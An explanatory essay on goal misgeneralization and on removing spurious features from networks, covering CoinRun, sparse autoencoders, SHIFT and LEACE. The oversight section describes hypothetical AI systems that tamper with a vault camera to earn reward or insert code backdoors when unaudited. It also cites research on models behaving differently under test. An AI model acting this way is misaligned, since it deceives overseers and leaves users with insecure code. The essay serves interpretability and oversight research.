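# Removing spurious features inside a network to correct what it has learned to pursue

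## What would it mean to remove a proxy goal from inside a network?

Neural networks learn from labelled examples or rewards, and a finite set of either usually fits more than one rule. A network can therefore learn a rule its designers did not intend and still score perfectly, as long as both rules give the same results in training. The mistake appears later, in a situation where they give different results. One type of repair finds the trained network's internal representation of the unintended rule and deletes it. Researchers have made this work on small text classifiers. It is much less clear whether it could correct an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal.

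### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of the problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game where a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The game generates its levels procedurally, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Collecting the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else earned a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

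The agent, a network that takes in the screen's pixels and outputs an action, was trained by reinforcement learning. It tries different actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. If the designers had instead given ten points for reaching the right-hand end, every training episode would have given the same reward at practically the same moment. The algorithm works from those rewards, so it would have made the same adjustments. The reward was correct, but it could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the end".

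When the researchers moved the coin to a random spot, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, here the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different target that earned the same reward in training, here the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal.

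Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for distinguishing this from incompetence. They compare two explanations of the agent's behavior: it was pursuing some reward function, or it was following a fixed policy with no goal. If the first explanation makes the observed path more probable and the reward is low, they classify the failure as one of goals. In a small grid world, where they could calculate these probabilities, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

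Even "go to the end" was a guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned. To test it against "go to the wall", the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The training method also uses a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and its estimates peaked just before the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies, so anyone who wants to delete a proxy goal has to specify which one.

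The CoinRun training levels are *ambiguous data*, meaning that the intended and unintended signals always agree on them. *Disambiguating data* are cases where the two signals disagree, labelled or rewarded according to the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this distinction exactly for agents. A level fails to distinguish two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never favour the intended goal over the proxy. A few distinguishing levels may not suffice either. If they make up a share α of training and the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. A training process that stops within α of the best possible score may therefore stop at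 that policy.

That result shows what can happen. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Videos on a later project page, *Goal Misgeneralization*, show an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level and then fetched it wherever it lay. Mazes required more variety. An agent that had to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

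Classifiers have the same trouble with *spurious features*, properties that predict the right answer in training but are not what the task is about. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier mostly learned the spurious feature, gender.

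If disambiguating data exist, the obvious fix is to train on them. Marks and colleagues are interested in cases where nobody has such data. In some cases, each class's examples may come from a different source, so that source and class coincide in all the data collected. With language models that learn from human ratings, the worry is that "what the overseer approves of" and "what is desirable" predict the ratings equally well. On problems too hard for the raters to judge, nobody can supply the labels that would separate the two. The remaining option in both cases is to look inside the network.

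### Directions, probes and dictionaries

When a network processes an input, each layer passes the next a list of numbers, called its *activations*. A list of *n* numbers is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and concepts often seem to correspond to directions in that space. The further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of this "linear representation hypothesis", in which some concepts are represented this way, from a strong form, in which all are. The evidence it cites supports the weak form. An older version, in which every concept takes up exactly one dimension, has not held up.

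There are two common ways to find the directions. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations to predict a chosen concept, such as whether a biography describes a woman. Training a probe takes little compute, but it requires labels for a concept chosen in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts probes with dictionary learning, an unsupervised method that takes more compute and tries to break the activations down completely, without anyone naming a concept first.

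The usual tool for dictionary learning is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. The dictionary has to be large because networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts share neurons ("superposition") and single neurons are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions.

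A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, and suppose the dictionary contains a direction (1, 0, 0) that responds to nursing words and a direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) that responds to female names. The autoencoder might write:

(3.9, 2.3, 0.2) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0.1, −0.1, 0.2)

Each direction with its coefficient is an *SAE feature*. The nursing feature is active at 2, the names feature at 3, all others at 0. The last bracket is error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. (A real SAE also adds a constant vector.)

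*Ablation* means setting a feature's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, while the model runs. Zeroing the names feature subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the later layers receive (2.1, −0.1, 0.2). If the feature's average activation were 1, setting it to that average would give them (2.7, 0.7, 0.2).

Two details of this sum matter for real networks. First, the ablation leaves the error term in place, along with any trace of gender in it. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Second, the directions overlap, so removing an unwanted signal can damage a wanted one. A later layer that reads along the nursing direction now reads 2.1 instead of 3.9, even though the ablation didn't change the nursing feature.

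It is also unclear to what extent the directions come from the model rather than the method. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that dictionary learning assumes activations are well described as sparse sums of parts, and that it inevitably splits up concepts that form a hierarchy. A feature with a clear label may be partly a product of that assumption. Ablating the feature and observing the output is a better check than the label.

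### When behaviour cannot settle the matter

Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, has made a general case for judging a model by its cognition, meaning the computation that leads to its outputs. He calls this *cognition-based oversight*.

Training selects the models that score highest, but Marks argues that real scores measure something closer to human approval, which some bad models would also earn. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its overseers score it by whether the diamond still appears on the vault camera. The system would score as well by tampering with the camera as by stopping a thief. Or suppose a model writes secure code when it expects a close audit and inserts backdoors when it does not. Marks presents both cases as hypothetical. Most oversight methods try to get good and bad models to produce different outputs, then help a human see which is better,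 for instance by having the models debate. Marks makes the pessimistic assumption that this has failed, so the only remaining evidence is what happens inside the model between input and output.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion through a formal argument. If a model can detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify how it is disposed to behave in general. The tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class of models that all comply under test. Much of this follows directly from the definitions, but the paper also usefully shows that ordinary fine-tuning produces such a model. A small Llama model complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and less reliably when the same intent was only implied. Santos-Grueiro concludes only that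 behavioural tests support a weaker claim than people draw from them, not that they are worthless.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues, however, that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour to convince anyone. On this view, malign-looking internal reasoning could count as evidence if it also predicted what the model went on to do. This is a fair constraint on using internals to persuade a sceptic. It matters less when using them to decide what to edit, because researchers can then test the edited model's behaviour, if they have the data to do so.

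Marks turns his case into a precise problem, *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. A task has a distribution *D* of inputs and correct labels, part of which, *D*ₐ, is ambiguous. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, give the same output for every input in *D*ₐ. One does roughly the intended task and is more accurate on *D* as a whole, while the other does something closely related. The problem is to tell which is which from samples of *D*ₐ and the classifiers' internal activations, without any labelled example on which they disagree.

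In the hard version, the investigator has no task inputs outside *D*ₐ, so they can never run the classifiers on an input where they disagree. In the relaxed version, the investigator has inputs outside *D*ₐ but not their labels. The vault example fits the relaxed version naturally, because the overseers have some recordings where they trust the camera and many more where it may have been fooled. Both versions allow general unlabelled data, such as the text a language model was first trained on.

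That last allowance makes the distinction less clear, because a large text corpus surely mentions male nurses. Someone who interprets a feature by looking at corpus text that activates it has, in effect, seen inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Marks thinks this matters little for the biographies, because you could recognise a feature that fires on female pronouns from the ambiguous biographies alone, and it would be odd to suspect that it fires only when those pronouns refer to a nurse. He grants that for subtler behaviours in larger models, there may be more serious alternative interpretations.

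He chose classifiers because "identical behaviour" is easy to define for them, and he believes they keep most of the technical difficulty. That belief needs testing, because a classifier gives one answer per input and does not have to pursue anything.

### Representing, depending, pursuing

An edit to a network might change what the model can represent, meaning the information its activations carry. Probes can test for this: if a probe could predict gender from the activations before the edit and no probe of that kind can afterwards, the edit has removed information that such probes could use. Concept erasure aims to edit activations so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict a labelled concept.

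Removing a proxy goal might also change what the model's decision depends on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a language model depends on a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how the predictions change. High probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model used the property. The test's reliability depends on how precisely the property is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares an older removal method with two more precise ones and finds that, in two cases out of three, deleting random directions hurt the model more than the older method's targeted deletion. This did not happen with the more precise methods, so a drop in performance after using them is better evidence that the model had been using the property.

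Both kinds of change are well documented in classifiers. Erasure methods remove the information that linear probes can detect. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), proposed by Marks and colleagues, ablates the SAE features that a human judges irrelevant to the task. It cut the biography classifier's agreement with gender from 87% to 54%, close to chance. SHIFT can do this without removing all gender information from the activations, because it targets the features that most affect the classifier's answer.

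What a model pursues across situations is harder to identify, and it is what matters for agents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to a goal square, and trained probes that could recover a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, from its activations. When they placed a useless key in a grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. We can't tell from the map whether the key is a second goal or a distraction, because an agent can represent the goal's location accurately and still move towards something else.

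Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Methods that look for goals inside a model assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states, and they ask how to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The CoinRun work suggests that this difficulty is real but can sometimes be overcome. "Move right" and "go to the wall" looked like the same goal until somebody built a wall that the agent could walk through. We can learn what an agent pursues from how its behaviour changes across many such variations, and showing that an edit has changed the goal would require testing the edited agent across them too.

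Deleting a proxy goal also doesn't determine what replaces it. The biography classifier was built on a language model that had already learned about professions from general text, so it could still use that knowledge once gender was removed. The CoinRun agent never needed to learn about coins as such. It may have had some tendency to pursue them, since in levels where the coin had been moved, it reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent blind to coins would have. But the critic's estimates were no higher with a coin in view than without one. Ablating "go right" in that agent might make it turn towards the coin or just stand still.

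## How does SHIFT remove a spurious feature without disambiguating labels?

Most remedies for spurious features need disambiguating data, and the biographies used to train the professor–nurse classifier contain none. Gender labels for these biographies would match the profession labels exactly, so a probe trained on them would learn some blend of gender and profession. Concept-erasure methods such as LEACE start from labels for the unwanted concept, so with these data alone they could not erase gender without also erasing profession.

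In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues take their concepts from features that sparse autoencoders have already learned from general text. They use the ambiguous labels only to find which of those features the classifier relies on, and a person then decides which of these are irrelevant to the task. After ablating the irrelevant features, they can retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data to repair any damage.

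### Measuring a feature's effect

In symbols, the sum that an SAE writes for an activation x is

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a dictionary direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation (never negative), b is the constant vector and ε(x) is the error. Because the sum includes the error, it equals x exactly, so Marks and colleagues can substitute it for x inside the running model without changing any output. They can then adjust each feature separately.

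They did this at many points in two language models. For Pythia-70M, a very small model, they trained their own SAEs on the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input) and on three activations in every layer. These are the output of attention, which moves information between words; the output of the MLP, which processes each word's vector separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both outputs are added. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, they used published SAEs with 16,384 features each, three per layer across 26 layers. That is almost 1.3 million features, too many for anyone to read through.

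To shorten the list, they score each feature by how much the classifier's performance depends on it. The metric is the log loss, m = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and grows as that probability falls. The *indirect effect* of a feature on one biography is the change in loss when the feature is forced to zero:

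IE = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x)

The "do" means setting the value by hand while the rest of the model runs as usual. A positive result means the loss rises without the feature, so the classifier was using it to get the right answer.

Calculating the effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature on every biography, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from slopes. Training software can compute the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes as x changes, in a single backward pass through the network. The slope for any one feature is the dot product of that gradient with the feature's direction, ∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓm · vᵢ, so one pass gives the slopes for all the features.

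*Attribution patching* multiplies the slope at the feature's current value by the distance the feature would move:

ÎE = (0 − f) × ∂m/∂f

This treats the loss as a straight line between f and zero. *Integrated gradients* makes a weaker assumption. It measures the slope at ten evenly spaced points, 0, f/10, 2f/10 and so on up to 9f/10, and uses the average:

ÎE = (0 − f) × (average of the ten slopes)

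The extra accuracy requires more than ten times the computation. Changing a feature in an early layer changes the features downstream of it, so the calculation has to go through the network in stages instead of handling all features at once.

### One feature, with made-up numbers

Take the biography of a female nurse in which, as in the earlier toy case, a female-names feature is active at 3 and a nursing feature at 2. Suppose that the classifier works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "nurse" and the probability of "professor", and computes them as

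log-odds = 1 × names + 0.5 × nursing = 3 + 1 = 4

Log-odds of 4 correspond to a 98.2% probability of "nurse" and a loss of 0.018. Setting the names feature to zero lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 73.1%, and raises the loss to 0.313. The exact indirect effect is 0.313 − 0.018 = 0.295.

Attribution patching badly underestimates this effect. At the current value of 3, the classifier is almost certain, so a small change in the names feature hardly affects the loss. The slope there is −0.018, which gives an estimate of (0 − 3) × (−0.018) = 0.054. But the slope steepens to −0.27 on the way to zero. Integrated gradients uses the average of the ten slopes, −0.111, and gives 0.334, which is slightly too high but much closer.

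Because a feature may fire on several words of a biography, the method next adds up its effects within each biography, then takes the mean over all biographies in the training set. Suppose the names feature fires on a single word in every nurse's biography and never in a professor's. Its mean effect is then half the figure above, or 0.167 by integrated gradients and 0.027 by attribution patching. In the Pythia experiment, Marks and colleagues kept features whose average effect was larger than 0.1 in absolute value, so they would keep the names feature if they used integrated gradients but miss it if they used attribution patching.

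The toy case exaggerates the difference. When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences, attribution patching was generally good and was less accurate mainly in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there, so they used that method throughout.

Suppose a person inspects the names feature, judges it irrelevant to profession and ablates it, along with a male-names feature that has a weight of −1. Before the ablation, a male nurse whose biography activates the male-names feature at 3 and the nursing feature at 2 had log-odds of −3 + 1 = −2, so the classifier labeled him a professor with 88% confidence. After the ablation, his log-odds are 1, the same as the female nurse's, and the classifier labels both correctly. Her log-odds have fallen from 4 to 1, however, because a weight of 0.5 on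 nursing was enough when names contributed most of the log-odds. Retraining on the ambiguous biographies can increase that weight to 2, which raises both nurses' log-odds to 4.

### Feature circuits

The features that pass the threshold form the nodes of a *feature circuit*. SAE errors with large enough effects can also be nodes, although people can't interpret them. Links connect the nodes, and the weight of a link is the effect that an upstream feature has on the metric through its direct influence on one downstream feature, with the routes through other features held fixed. SHIFT deletes nodes and doesn't use the links, but the links help explain how a model arrives at an answer.

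A list of estimated effects is only useful if the features on it really drive the behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested this on grammar instead of biographies, using sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where the model must continue with "have" and not "has". Here they had pairs of sentences that differed only in the subject's number, so they could replace a feature's activation with its value in the partner sentence instead of with zero. For a circuit C they calculated its *faithfulness*:

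(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and m(∅) is the score with everything set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Feature circuits recovered most of the performance with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to recover half. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because an error node is a whole vector and carries far more information than one neuron can. The evaluation also excluded the first third of each circuit, since early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

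The reverse test is more relevant to SHIFT. For verb choice at least, ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit was enough to eliminate the model's ability, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The grammar circuits also showed that more than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Some features detected the subject's number and promoted matching verbs wherever they appeared. Others carried the number forward to the end of the clause between subject and verb. Anyone deleting this behaviour would have to recognise both mechanisms.

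### The judgement and the deletion

For the biographies, the Pythia circuit contained 67 features and the Gemma circuit 46. Marks and colleagues looked up each one on Neuronpedia, a website that displays the passages on which a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One Pythia feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for ablation. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. Many others detected gendered pronouns or names.

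Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to profession. That left three features in Gemma's circuit, but the model still has thousands of others to classify with, because the threshold only limits which features a person has to read. Features with effects below it stay in the model and keep working. Some features with large effects also stay because Marks and colleagues could not tell what they did, such as the Gemma features that fire mainly on the marker that opens every text.

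These judgements depend on people being able to interpret the features. In a separate survey, people rated the interpretability of Pythia's SAE features and neurons from 0 to 100. The SAE features with the largest effects on the biography task scored 81.5 on average, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen SAE features and 36.0 for the neurons with the largest effects. The raters came from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The scores also measure only how clear a feature seemed to the raters, who could have been wrong about what it does.

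### The biographies experiment

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each with a profession and a gender. They are short and often reveal both in the first line. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* includes two examples. One opens with "She" and describes a nurse's career at a burns centre, then mentions that she is a mother of two. The other lists an engineer's university posts after "completing his education".

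Marks and colleagues drew two sets from this dataset. They used the ambiguous set for training and measured the results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

To build a classifier, they averaged the residual-stream activations at one layer over all the words of a biography, then trained a linear classification head on those averages using the ambiguous set. They kept the language model fixed. For Pythia, they chose the layer that did best on held-out ambiguous biographies. For Gemma, many layers did equally well, so they consulted the balanced set this once and picked the layer whose classifier generalised worst, to leave as much room as possible for improvement. This choice doesn't tune SHIFT, but it means Gemma's original figures are not typical of a classifier built on that model.

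The comparison methods take some explaining:

- Random ablation removes the same number of SAE features as SHIFT, chosen at random.
- *Concept bottleneck probing* describes each biography by its similarity to 20 keywords, among them "nurse", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers alone.
- The two *skylines* use the balanced set's gender labels, which SHIFT never sees, to pick the 55 or 43 features, or neurons, that contribute most to predicting gender.
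- The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the balanced set.

Profession accuracy is the share of correct answers. Gender accuracy is the share that would be correct if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should get about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

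| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
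| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Let P be profession accuracy and G be gender accuracy, both in percent. Because the four groups are equal in size, average accuracy is P + G − 50 on the two groups that appeared in training, and P − G + 50 on the male nurses and female professors. The original Pythia classifier therefore scored about 99% on the first two groups and 25% on the other two, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

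In Pythia, most of the improvement came from ablation, which raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% before any retraining. Retraining added another 4.6 points, bringing accuracy to the oracle's level. Worst-group accuracy remained slightly below the oracle's, at 89.0% compared with 91.9%.

In Gemma, ablation removed the bias but also damaged the classifier's ability to do the task. Gender accuracy fell from 81.9% to 51.5%, so the classifier had practically stopped using gender, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on the two groups from training fell from over 99% to about 78%. The figures also imply that, of the male nurses and the female professors, the classifier got one group right about half the time and the other almost always. This would fit a classifier that had started to favour one profession regardless of gender, which could easily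 happen if the ablated features had contributed more to one answer than the other. A new head can correct for that, and retraining did raise profession accuracy to 95.0%, equal to the oracle's.

Retraining on the ambiguous set doesn't undo the repair, even though gender still predicts every label there. The new head could have used any trace of gender that the ablation had left, but gender accuracy stayed at 52%, which suggests that whatever remained was less useful to it than the evidence about profession. Marks and colleagues retrained only the head, so the language model could not rebuild the features they had removed.

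### What the comparisons establish

Random ablation changed almost nothing, so the benefit does not come from deleting features in general. However, this is a fairly weak control. In Pythia's residual stream, only 54 to 108 of the dictionary's tens of thousands of features are active on an average word, and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect. The control shows that it matters to choose features that influence the classifier. A test of whether the human judgements also matter would be to ablate 55 features drawn at random from the 67 in the circuit, but Marks and colleagues do not report one.

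They argue that their judgements were close to the best possible because SHIFT without retraining roughly matched the feature skyline. It equalled the skyline on Pythia's profession accuracy and fell 4.8 points short on Gemma's. But any two ways of choosing 55 features out of 67 must share at least 43, and any two ways of choosing 43 out of 46 must share at least 40, so the skyline could hardly have differed much from the human choice. SHIFT's apparent lead over the skyline in Pythia's worst group, 76.0% against 62.9%, should not count for much either, because the skyline's figures seem inconsistent. Its other two figures would put every group above 68% if the four groups were exactly equal in size.

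The comparison with neurons is more convincing. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to capitalized words, so an annotator could not tell whether it related to gender or profession. The neuron skyline doesn't require interpretation because it uses gender labels to choose which neurons to delete, but it still does poorly. In Gemma, it made the classifier more dependent on gender and reduced worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The neurons that contributed most to gender were also useful for profession, so deleting them removed information about both.

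Concept bottleneck probing is SHIFT's main competitor because it also needs only ambiguous labels, though it relies on a list of what is relevant, whereas SHIFT relies on a list of what is irrelevant. Its classifier is trained on the ambiguous set after the keywords are used to filter the inputs, so the fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT's profession accuracy was higher by about 10 points in Pythia and 5 in Gemma. In Gemma, twenty well-chosen words therefore came close to SHIFT's accuracy without SAEs or any inspection of features. However, the method requires someone to name the right words, which is easy when the task is to tell nurses from professors.

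### What "label-free" covers

SHIFT uses labels to train the original classifier, to calculate the log loss that ranks the features, and to retrain the head. All of these labels are ambiguous, and the method uses no labelled examples on which gender and profession disagree. According to Marks and colleagues, it also uses no additional unlabelled biographies.

SHIFT does use a lot of unlabelled text. The SAEs for Pythia were trained on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from The Pile, a large public text collection. That is substantial training, but it is needed only once per model, and the same SAEs can then be used for any task.

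The rest comes from human judgement. The ambiguous labels contain no preference for profession over gender, so no algorithm could extract one from them. In the Pythia experiment, a person supplied that preference through 67 yes-or-no decisions about features, which required understanding what the classifier was for. Marks and colleagues note that annotators may differ in such decisions.

They also claim that SHIFT works without anyone knowing in advance what the spurious signal is. The procedure allows for this, since an annotator who had never thought about gender would still notice dozens of features for pronouns and women's names. But the experiment doesn't really test the claim, because the people judging the features had themselves built a dataset in which gender was the spurious signal. Marks has since said that he isn't sure interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations.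 He is impressed that someone who already knows about the correlation can remove it without labelled data that isolate gender. The experiment supports this claim better, though only on an easy dataset. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later showed that features tied to individual words are enough on that dataset.

The worry about male nurses in a large corpus also applies to the unlabelled text. In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues say they interpreted features by reading passages from The Pile. In a forum exchange with Marks, a reader suspected that the interpretations worked mostly because of passages on which a biased and an unbiased classifier would disagree. If so, SHIFT would be closer in spirit to the relaxed version of Marks's problem than to the hard version he said it solved.

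Marks's answer, that the ambiguous biographies alone would have worked about as well, has good reason behind it. The labels are ambiguous for whole biographies, but a feature fires on particular words. A female-pronoun feature and a nursing feature would both be active in every nurse's biography and in no professor's, so their total activations might look alike. But one would fire on "she" and the other on "hospital", so an annotator could tell them apart without seeing a male nurse's biography.

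Someone could easily settle the disagreement for the biographies by showing annotators only passages from the ambiguous set, having them judge the same 67 features, and checking whether they still pick the same 55.

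## What do LEACE and related erasure methods do, and what do they guarantee?

SHIFT depends on a person to say which features are about gender. If every biography also had a gender label, and both professions included men and women, an algorithm could use the labels alone to work out what to remove. Concept erasure works this way, without a dictionary of features or anyone to interpret them. The best-known method, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), provably prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept on the data LEACE was fitted to, while changing the activations as little as possible. The proof does not cover nonlinear probes, and LEACE can also remove some of the intended signal when that signal is correlated with the concept.

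### Earlier methods and their collateral damage

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in 2020. It trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the direction the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probes fail. Their later method, RLACE (2022), uses gradient-based training to optimize a projection and a linear classifier against each other. The classifier is trained to recover the concept from the projected activations, and the projection is trained to prevent that.

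Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, that INLP also damages useful parts of the activations that are unrelated to the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods by erasing part of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from BERT, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the tag better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left no information about the tag that a linear probe could use.

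The choice of eraser also changed which layer seemed to matter most. Erasure harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little harm before layer 8. Someone using INLP to find where BERT relies on part of speech would probably have picked the wrong layer.

### When no linear predictor can find the concept

Let x be an activation and z a concept label of 0 or 1. A linear predictor of z gives each activation a score b + w·x. *Linear guardedness* means that no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the score, including log loss and squared error. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the two groups, z = 1 and z = 0, have the same mean activation.

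If both groups have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each of a predictor's scores with the average score of its group cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, groups with the same mean activation also have the same average score, so the replacement is a constant guess.

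For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under log loss, which gives every example the probability p. As the weights w move away from zero, the gradient of the expected loss is −Cov(x, z), where

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

and m₁ and m₀ are the two group means. If the means differ, this covariance is not zero, so a small step along it lowers the loss and a linear predictor beats the constant guess. The same formula shows that "equal means" and "zero covariance between activation and concept" are one condition. With more than two groups, every group mean has to be the same.

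The guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one group has activations of −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with log loss will learn nothing. But the rule "negative means the first group" is still right two-thirds of the time.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Ax + b, for a matrix A and a constant vector b. If c stands for Cov(x, z), the covariance after the edit is Ac, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when Ac = 0. The matrix has to collapse the direction c, but infinitely many matrices do that. Belrose and colleagues chose the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖². It has three steps:

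1. Whiten the activations: subtract their mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Their covariance with the concept is Wc.
2. Project: remove each whitened activation's component along Wc.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by the inverse of W and add the mean back.

Written as one formula, with P for the projection onto Wc, this is

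r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Whitening makes the change as small as possible. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so changing a weight by δ adds exactly δ² to the mean squared change. Guardedness requires the weight on the direction Wc to be zero, and changing any other weight would only increase the mean squared change.

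For a binary concept the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The numerator of the fraction is, up to scale, the best linear prediction of z from x. LEACE estimates the concept from every coordinate that helps, then subtracts along c, the direction in which the group means differ. The direction it measures along is usually different from c, so the projection is *oblique*, meaning that it does not move points perpendicularly onto the space where they land.

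Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference between LEACE and perpendicular projection with a two-feature example. Let x₁ and z be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ covaries with z, so the best perpendicular projection sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE predicts z as x₂ − x₁, which is exactly right in this example, and subtracts it from x₂. That leaves (x₁, x₁), for a mean squared change of 1. Both edits erase z completely, but LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that came from x₁.

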